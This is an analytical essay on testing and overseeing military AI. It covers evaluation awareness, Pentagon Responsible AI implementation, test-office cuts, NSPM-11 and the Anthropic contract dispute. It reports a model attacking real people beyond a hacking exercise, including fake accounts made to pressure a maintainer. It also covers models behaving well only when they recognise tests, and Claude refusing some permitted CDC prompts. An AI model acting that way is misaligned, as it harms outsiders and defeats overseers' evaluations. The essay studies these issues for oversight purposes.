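If a fifth of real uses take place in snow and the recognizer fails on half of those, it will fail at least 10 percent of the time overall. The 300 successful trials would not have revealed this. An enemy who learns of the weakness can raise the failure rate further by attacking in snow.

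It is also easy to choose test images that aren't independent. If the 300 images are frames from ten videos, each showing one tank driving past, the system will mostly get the frames within a video all right or all wrong. The testers then have closer to ten trials than 300, and ten successes show only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent.

Military testers know these problems and can reduce them by varying weather, range and background, and by running the recognizer where crews will use it. But these methods all require a list of conditions to test and a clear definition of failure, such as reporting a truck as a tank.

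### A model with no fixed task

A general-purpose language model has no fixed task, and its failures can be hard to define. The same model may summarize maintenance logs, write software and plan supply routes. Testing it on only 20 kinds of task, in ten languages and with five sets of software tools, would involve 1,000 combinations. At 300 trials per combination, testers would need 300,000 trials, and the results would not cover a 21st kind of task. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a summary left out something important, so two graders may report different failure rates for the same set of outputs.

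The principle of reliability already ties testing to defined uses, so an office could test and approve a model only for a specific task, such as summarizing maintenance logs. This is sensible, but it loses some of the benefit of buying a general-purpose model, and it works only if users keep to the approved task. Approval for that task would also provide little evidence about an agent with access to email, files and other software, because the agent could take actions that a test of summaries would not cover.

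Updates also make evaluation harder, because a vendor may replace a model several times a year and results for the old version do not automatically apply to the new one. Regression testing helps with known tasks, but it repeats old questions, so it is poor at finding new behavior.

### A model that recognizes the test

Unlike a tank recognizer, an AI model can behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a computer network with no real users. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

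If a model can recognize tests, the 300-trial calculation becomes unreliable, and running more trials does not easily fix it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real uses but always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 99 percent of tests. It will misbehave in only 0.05 percent of trials (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005), so its chance of passing all 300 is 0.9995³⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. If it could not recognize tests, its chance would be about one in five million.

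The testers would therefore most likely report a failure rate below 1 percent for a model whose true rate was 5 percent. They would need about 6,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 59 for a model that cannot recognize tests. If the model recognized every test, no number of trials would be enough. Being unobserved is a condition of use, like snow, but testers cannot sample it as easily as they can run tests in winter.

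### Four activities that share the name of testing

People often use "testing" for activities that answer different questions. The supply office's AI agent, which closes repair requests to shorten a backlog, shows the difference.

| Activity | Question about the agent | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Testing against requirements | Does it handle 95 percent of requests correctly within a day? | It misses the target |
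| Red teaming | Can an attacker misuse it, for instance by hiding an instruction in a repair form? | An attack works |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Could it break into a computer network if someone told it to and its safeguards were off? | It succeeds |
| Alignment assessment | Does it close requests without repairs, or conceal what it did, though nobody wanted that? | It does so, or behaves well only when it expects a check |

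Only testing against requirements has a natural pass mark. A red team searches for weaknesses, so if it finds none, the system may be secure or the team may have been too small or too slow. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers try to get the model's best performance, often by removing its safeguards. An alignment assessment examines what the model tends to do with its abilities. A model with dangerous skills could never use them against its users' wishes, while a less skilled one could regularly deceive its users.

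AI capabilities are becoming harder to evaluate as models become too capable for existing tests. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluation group METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR wanted a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities but could not establish one with those tasks, and said it would need more hard ones. It still judged, using other evidence as well, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

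An exercise by the UK AI Security Institute shows how a capability evaluation can raise a question of alignment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute gave Mythos 5 a standard hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

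A scorecard for the exercise would record only whether the model had retrieved the data. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario to learn why the model had attacked outsiders (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so simple confusion about whether the target was real does not explain them well. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the scenario as a test. The lower attack rate might come from better alignment, from recognizing the test, or from both.

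### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's June 2026 progress report frames the alignment question as whether AI agents would "attempt harmful actions". METR (2026) sorts known incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's boundaries and how deceptive it was. A company that wants to show its models are safe must also argue about incidents that have not happened yet.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings through a series of claims, which include the following:

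- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious damage without anyone noticing.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- It is very unlikely that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
- The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
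- If misalignment did exist, monitoring and other safeguards would probably, or at least somewhat probably, prevent a catastrophe.

No single test could establish these claims. Anthropic's argument that it has not missed pervasive misalignment, for example, combines experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment of them. One limitation listed in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

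Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, but they agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

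A military tester would find it unusual that the reviewers accepted the conclusion but little of the evidence offered for it. If limited capability is the main reason for reassurance, that reassurance will weaken as the models improve, even if their alignment stays the same. An ordinary requirement, such as recognizing 95 percent of tanks, does not become harder to certify as the recognizer improves.

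Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its feedback. Still, METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish, while DOT&E has a legal duty to report to Congress.

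An earlier review had found similar problems. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's sabotage risk report on another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and it knew of minor misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed. It based part of its confidence on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence from real use is less affected by models recognizing tests, but it arrives after release and provides little information about rare events.

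Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that outside evaluators can yet audit safety claims in the usual sense. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and military T&E has standards for guns and radars but none for this kind of risk.

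### What passed to civilian bodies

The clearest borrowing from defense is the term "TEVV", short for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST used in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. A Pentagon working group on autonomy had used the same abbreviation in the title of a 2015 strategy, and the Defense Department's May 2021 memo called for a "TE/VV" framework. The National Security Commission on AI also used TEVV in its 2021 report. The individual words are common in engineering, but the combination is unusual enough to suggest that NIST took it from defense circles.

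The practice of testing AI is harder to credit to either defense or civilian agencies alone. NIST ran speech recognition evaluations for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, starting in the 1980s, and in 1992 it began a series of text search evaluations with defense funding. A defense program in the 1990s also paid for early tests of face recognition, which NIST later continued. Researchers worked on the same task with the same data, and NIST compared their results. The funding is stronger evidence of defense influence than the abbreviation, because without it NIST would probably have run fewer evaluations or started later. But the two sides developed the methods together, and NIST contributed the expertise in measurement.

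NIST also recommends separating the people who build models from those who verify and validate them. DOT&E was created for a similar reason, but the idea could just as plausibly have come from bank regulation. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator had already told banks that people independent of a financial model's developers should help validate it.

Red teaming began in the military. Cold War planners used a "red" team to play the Soviet side in war games, and in the 1970s the Air Force sponsored attempts to break into its own computers. Roger Schell, one of the people behind the Orange Book, co-wrote a 1974 study of one such attempt. The practice reached AI companies mainly through the computer security industry rather than through the Pentagon's AI norms. President Biden's October 2023 order made red teaming part of federal AI policy and used the Defense Production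 Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results.

The civilian AI institutes drew on people and methods from outside defense testing. The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, housed at NIST, also in November 2023. Both concentrated on dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI companies and nonprofits had developed many of the evaluations for these capabilities. The British taskforce worked with ARC Evals (now METR), and the American institute hired Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, as its head of AI safety. National security officials advised the British taskforce and may have affected its choice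 of threats, but its methods did not come from military acceptance testing.

### What flowed back to the Pentagon

By then, the Pentagon was borrowing from the civilian side too. The 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit drew on NIST's framework, the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, and a civilian engineering standard on ethics in system design. The department had kept its own terms despite Emelia Probasco's advice, but its staff used NIST's material to help put the five principles into practice.

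President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 gave a civilian body, the US AI Safety Institute, a role in national security testing. It made the institute the government's main contact with companies for voluntary tests of advanced models before and after release. The institute was to examine whether models could assist cyberattacks, speed the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious actions autonomously. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy kept the classified work on cyber and nuclear threats. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce for joint testing, with members from the Pentagon and other departments.

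This arrangement is nearly the reverse of the one in 1984, when Directive 145 gave defense officials the lead in computer security. The civilian institute had relationships with AI companies and the military had classified knowledge of the threats, so neither could do the whole job well alone.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained the companies' main contact for testing and led unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That September it published an evaluation of the performance, security and censorship of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of CAISI's national security work belongs under dangerous capabilities or red teaming, because finding that a model can help make a weapon doesn't show whether it would deceive its users.

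### The cuts to the test office

While civilian testers gained a national security role, the Pentagon's independent test office lost most of its civilian staff. On May 27, 2025, Secretary Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The memo limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and restricted it to work required by law. It ended contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some back after 60. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year and to field weapons faster.

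Reports differ on how many people worked there before the memo. Military Times (2025) cited a defense official's figures of 82 civilians and 12 military members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's count of 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. By either count, the memo removed well over half of the civilian staff. Military Times (2026) reported six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, and a partial recovery to 45 positions by September. That equals the memo's 30 civilians plus 15 military personnel, so it may simply be the planned size.

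The office also oversaw fewer programs. It had 173 on its list in May 2025 and later removed 90 because they were cancelled, merged or judged to no longer need oversight. If it added none, 83 remained. The ratio would then have risen from about 1.6 programs per civilian employee in GAO's count to about 2.8 for each of the 30 positions, so the shorter list did not make up for the smaller staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that troops would get weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The halt in contractor support also disrupted access to test data for about two months, because the nonprofit Institute for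 Defense Analyses managed the data for the office. The staff have an interest in a larger office, which may affect their view of the risk, but the disruption to data access does not depend on their judgment.

A gap in the law also affects AI programs. The office must approve operational test plans for major acquisition programs, but many AI tools are too small to qualify, and others go through faster purchasing routes. Staff members worried that the services could use one of these routes, the "middle tier" of acquisition, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The cover letter to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure oversight of such programs. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth had made acting head of the office, signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March 2026. The office was still reviewing its workload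 that June.

### Testing that comes too late

GAO's December 2025 report found that the department's testing often starts too late to help. GAO compared the department's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, using digital models of the product, and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but those for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. GAO found no evidence that eight programs it examined had put the practices into effect.

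Old reporting habits contributed to the delays. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had usually waited until the final report was signed to share their findings, so engineers lost time to fix faults. Such a delay harms a fighter jet program, but it can make the findings useless for an AI model that the vendor replaces every few months.

The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected one, a recommendation to include agreements with end users in test plans, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. Although GAO did not set out to assess AI testing, its findings are relevant to it because the JAIC and the Defense Innovation Unit had also recommended repeated tests and user feedback.

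Hegseth and GAO both wanted weapons delivered faster. GAO favored bringing testers in earlier. In a November 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the department to modernize test facilities and streamline requirements, but also to reduce test oversight. The January 2026 AI strategy treated testing as a "blocker". Earlier testing could save time by finding faults while they are cheap to fix, but nobody can know in advance whether less oversight will save time, because it does so only if the tests would have found nothing important.

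In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the Defense Department to form a team on AI model assessment and oversight. By June 2027, the team must develop a standard framework for assessing the department's models, covering performance, testing, security and ethical use. A common framework would let one office reuse another's results. But vendors will probably have replaced many of today's models by that date, so the framework will need to specify when a new version requires a new assessment, as Directive 3000.09 already does for autonomous weapons.

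## Whether the Pentagon followed its own norms

The five ethical principles describe what AI should be like but do not assign work to anyone. The Pentagon began assigning work in May 2021, 15 months after adopting the principles. By then, Executive Order 13960 had cited them as a precedent for civilian agencies. The order's drafters could copy the Pentagon's wording, but the Pentagon had few results for them to learn from.

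### Six tenets and 64 lines of effort

In May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed a memo that set six "foundational tenets" for the Pentagon's Responsible AI program. GAO listed the tenets in its October 2026 report.

| Tenet | What the department committed itself to |
|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and accountability, both department-wide and in each component |
| Warfighter trust | Training, and a test framework with real-time monitoring and user feedback |
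| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and guidance for managing risk from design through purchase and use |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in the written requirements for AI systems |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with industry, universities and allies |
| AI workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people who can apply the principles |

The tenets are easier to audit than the principles. Engineers may disagree about whether a targeting program is "reliable", but they can check whether its written requirements mention monitoring.

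In 2022 the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to particular offices. Much of the work went to the military services, defense agencies and other major components of the department rather than to the CDAO. One of the first tasks these components completed was appointing Responsible AI leads. The Pathway aimed to speed up AI adoption as well as make it ethical, on the expectation that people would adopt AI sooner if they had good reason to trust it.

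By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings. The department had finished the other 35, or 55 percent, in nearly four years. The count is a rough measure of progress, because appointing an official counts as much as building a test tool.

The tenets' weak legal status may explain some of the delay. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that people building AI at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important. But she said the tenets were set out in a memo, "not a department instruction".

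### Ten projects out of 378

GAO surveyed the five military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies between June 12 and August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An official from each of the ten components answered questions about one AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance data and improving tactical decisions. GAO's descriptions of the projects were current through March 2026.

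Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, and four said theirs had not. Four said none of the project's requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know whether there would be any.

A team that looks for risks in a targeting tool will usually find some, so finding them does not mean the team failed to follow the tenets. The six teams that found risks may have done better work than the four that did not. The answers about requirements are more worrying. Without a written limit on false alarms or a written requirement for audit logs, testers may never check for either, and the vendor has no duty to meet the limit or supply the logs. Uncertainty about monitoring also weakens the principle of governability, which depends on someone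 noticing a failure.

GAO warned against generalizing from the survey. The ten projects were fewer than 3 percent of the 378 the department had reported by February 2026, and GAO did not choose them at random. It took one from each component, so a service with dozens of projects counted no more than an agency with a few. Even with a random sample, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 12 and 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. CDAO officials also thought the real total was probably higher than 378, so nobody had a complete list to sample from.

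Even in a small sample, one project without any matching requirements would refute any claim by the department that it applied the tenets to all its AI. But the survey cannot show whether such projects are common.

The stage of a project also affects how serious a gap is. Czyz told NPR that some of the ten were at an early stage. A team still writing its requirements cannot yet align them with anything, though this is also the easiest time to add a monitoring requirement. The same gap would be much harder to excuse in a system close to deployment.

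GAO also reported that most of the projects had taken "at least initial steps" on the six tenets, and that every component had taken at least one step on governance. Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. But these are low thresholds, and the officials were reporting on their own organizations. They had more reason to exaggerate compliance than to understate it, so their unfavorable answers are more credible than their favorable ones.

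Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy cannot have caused the gaps in the survey, because GAO finished collecting answers almost five months before he signed it.

### The working council and the vacant posts

The Responsible AI Working Council, which coordinates the program among the components, stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and did not meet again until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. That work served similar aims, so the lapse seems more likely to have resulted from a staff shortage than from a decision to abandon the program.

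Even so, officials at four components said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. Air Force officials, who were designing their own oversight system, struggled to find out what other components did. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO thought the council might lapse again.

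A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) is mainly about these vacancies. With 378 projects, each of the three employees would have 126. That figure exaggerates their workload, because the components are supposed to do most of the work, but it shows how little help the division could give each project. Officials in the survey said better access to people who knew the guidelines would help them.

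More staff would not solve every problem. The Marine Corps noted in its response that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of vendors' proprietary models, which is a direct obstacle to the principle of traceability. The Pentagon can order its own engineers to document their systems, but it has to negotiate with commercial vendors for the same information.

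GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email but had done neither by October 22, eight days after the report came out.

### What earlier auditors found

Auditors had been reporting related weaknesses for years, and the department was quicker to fix those it could resolve by publishing a document. In an earlier review of AI strategy and collaboration, GAO recommended a more comprehensive strategy. It closed that recommendation as implemented after the CDAO issued a new data and AI strategy in November 2023. One reason GAO gave was that the strategy included the four principles of GAO's own AI Accountability Framework: data, governance, performance and monitoring. GAO, which works for Congress, was judging a defense document partly by a civilian norm.

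GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration have remained open longer, and both were still open in May 2026. GAO advised the department to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. Until that work is done, it is hard to know how many specialists the department has or needs. The department partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out both recommendations.

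The department's inspector general (DoD OIG) evaluated how well the CDAO governed and bought AI, and made two recommendations. By the time the report appeared, the inspector general had verified the action taken on one and closed it. The other was "resolved", which means only that management had agreed to act or had proposed a remedy.

Civilian agencies share some of these weaknesses. GAO found that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA were among four agencies that did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. GSA did not do so even though OMB had chosen it to build the online repository where agencies are supposed to share such lessons.

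### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the Department of War strategy on January 9, 2026. It orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and begins with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technologists to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. GenAI.mil gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. The others cover simulation, turning intelligence into weapons, deterrence and office work. Each project had six months to give its users a first demonstration.

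Hegseth justified the strategy mainly by arguing that military AI is a race. In this view, commercial models improve too quickly for the department to work with versions that are "months or years old", and many of its procedures are left over from earlier technology and kinds of war. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. Under the strategy, the department would put tools in operators' hands, collect their feedback within days and update the tools faster than an enemy can adapt.

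A good argument for learning from use is that operators encounter conditions that testers forgot to list, and a model is less likely to mistake real work for a test. But people can learn from a failure only if they notice it, and they should risk it only if they can tolerate the consequences. An office worker can spot and discard a bad draft from a chatbot, but an officer who acts on a wrong target recommendation may not discover the mistake until after the strike.

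The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles in data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. It tells them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The Barrier Removal Board, which the under secretary for research and engineering was to establish, can waive testing rules set only by department policy, but not the law that requires independent approval of test plans for major programs. The board therefore has the most freedom over smaller AI tools, which that law does not cover.

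Another order requires the CDAO to arrange for the department to receive the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Testers will struggle to match that pace. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent on a single task takes roughly 3,000 trials, or 100 a day for the whole 30 days. Testers could run that many automated checks, but not that many exercises with troops.

The strategy also changes how the department judges its AI work. The CDAO is to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them, and how they affect missions. Use and mission effect will largely decide which systems keep their funding. A tool that fails often should eventually lose users, but one with rare and serious errors could remain popular.

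Both the 2022 plan and the 2026 strategy were meant to speed up adoption, but the officials behind them disagreed about what caused delay. The earlier officials thought that people hesitated to use AI because they did not trust it, so testing would save time in the long run. Hegseth blamed the procedures. Either view could be right about a particular project. An unnecessary second security approval only delays a scheduling tool, but a commander who has seen no test results may reasonably refuse to use a targeting tool.

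### A new meaning for Responsible AI

Under a heading about "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth required the department's models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers and of usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. He gave the CDAO 90 days to devise benchmarks for objectivity and ordered the department's acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language in contracts.

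These conditions apply to vendors' models, while the 2021 tenets mostly placed duties on the department's own staff. A model could satisfy both conditions and still fail in fog, keep no logs and have no off switch. An office could also follow all five ethical principles while using a model that fails the second condition because its developer forbids its use in autonomous weapons.

Hegseth did not rescind the five principles, and the strategy does not mention them. It orders the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with it. The strategy therefore overrides the older documents where they conflict, but they otherwise remain in place. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing the principles, and the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 includes them. Officials also still use some of the reasoning behind them. A defense official told NOTUS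 in June 2026 that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", much as the principle of responsibility requires.

### The president's directive of June 2026

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, outranks Hegseth's strategy and differs from it on testing. The memorandum calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term.

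| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | Closest earlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | NIST's "reliable" |
| Robustness | Maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | NIST's "robustness", and the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 draft |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue given objectives | Part of alignment |
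| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system and take corrective action | The Pentagon's "governable" |

The definitions of reliability and robustness are almost identical to those in an international technical standard that NIST quotes in its 2023 framework. This is good evidence that the president's drafters borrowed from civilian sources. Some of the NIST vocabulary that Emelia Probasco recommended to the Pentagon in 2022 has therefore reached it through the White House.

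Steerability is closer to alignment than anything in the five principles, because it concerns the goals a system pursues as well as how well it performs. But it covers only people's ability to shape the system, and a model could respond well to training yet behave differently when it detects that nobody is checking. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritize research on all four properties, as far as their budgets allow.

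Controllability does not explicitly include the power to switch a system off, and NSPM-11 restricts who may have that power. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. A developer that found a dangerous fault would have to persuade officials to act. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

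Commentators disagreed about whether NSPM-11 made military AI policy more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, argued that it did, citing the testing requirement and a ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as "lip service". Klare has the better case on testing, at least when the memorandum is compared with the January strategy. EPIC's skepticism seems justified on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law.

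NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum and its accompanying guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) noted. That guidance had prohibited certain uses of AI, including removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement policy within 90 days but did not require it to keep those prohibitions.

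NSPM-11 assigns no testing role to the civilian AI institute at NIST, which had one under Biden's memorandum, or to any other part of the Commerce Department. It requires the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence to submit, by October 3, 2026, standard methods for testing AI used in national security. An executive order of June 2 extends further into civilian AI by authorizing the NSA, according to Klare, to decide which commercial models are advanced enough for a government review before release. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the two documents partly restore the lead that defense officials had under Directive 145 in 1984. But the review is voluntary for companies, and NSPM-11 did not abolish the civilian institute.

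## The "any lawful use" clause and the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon can bind its own staff with memos and directives, but it needs contracts to bind the companies that supply its AI. Its contract terms have changed since 2020. Early ones asked vendors to meet the five ethical principles, while the clause that Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered in January 2026 stops vendors from restricting lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to accept the clause, and two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the government's response.

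### The principles as contract standards

Soon after the department adopted the principles in February 2020, the JAIC hired Alka Patel, an attorney from Carnegie Mellon University, to lead a team that would apply them. According to Federal News Network's *Challenges of DoD’s Ethical Principles for AI*, one of the first steps was to include the principles as standards in requests for proposals, the documents in which an agency invites companies to bid, including one that led to an award to Booz Allen Hamilton that May. Vendors therefore saw the principles in bidding documents a year before Deputy Secretary Hicks assigned the department's own staff detailed work on them.

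Paul Lewis, who wrote the article, was an ethics director at the defense contractor BAE Systems. He expected "immense" implications for contractors and wanted the department to clarify terms such as "appropriate" and "unintended bias". Because the principles came without tests, the requirement may have changed contractors' proposals more than their products. Still, the Pentagon was using its purchasing power to ask for safeguards.

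### What the clause allows

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The strategy did not include a template for the clause. The version officials proposed to Anthropic would have let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use the company's model, Claude, "for all lawful uses". A developer that signs such a term agrees that its usage policy will not prohibit anything the law permits.

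The law, department policy, and the developer's usage policy can each limit what an official does with a commercial model. An official who obeys all three can use the model only for purposes that all three allow. If the contract includes an "any lawful use" clause, only the law and department policy limit its use.

The "any lawful use" clause leaves statutes and department policy in force, but it removes the limits set by the vendor's contract, which are the only ones of the three kinds that the government cannot change by itself. Congress can amend a statute, and a secretary can replace most department policies with a signature.

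The clause also does not change the model's training, so a model trained to decline certain requests may keep declining them after its developer has given up its usage policy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

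### A surveillance case and a weapons case

Suppose a defense analyst has phone location, purchase and browsing records for ten million Americans, all bought from commercial data brokers. The analyst wants a model to link the records into personal profiles and flag unusual behavior. In a second case, a unit wants a model to direct 50 armed drones to find and attack vehicles in an assigned area, with no operator approving the targets.

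| Limit | Profiles from purchased data | Drones that choose targets | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history from a phone company, but the rules for purchased data are less settled | The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not ban weapons for being autonomous | None |
| Department policy | Intelligence staff need an authorized purpose to collect information about Americans | Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment and, for this weapon, two senior reviews | None, but the department can change or waive the policy |
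| Anthropic's usage policy | Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Removed |

If the department's lawyers conclude that the analyst has an authorized purpose and may use the purchased records, only the usage policy prevents that use. The same could be true of the drones if senior officials approve them. The "any lawful use" clause matters most in cases like these, when officials want a use that is lawful or arguably lawful.

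### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic already worked closely with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for military users was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

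In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4 to March 4.

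Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from second-guessing military operations. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

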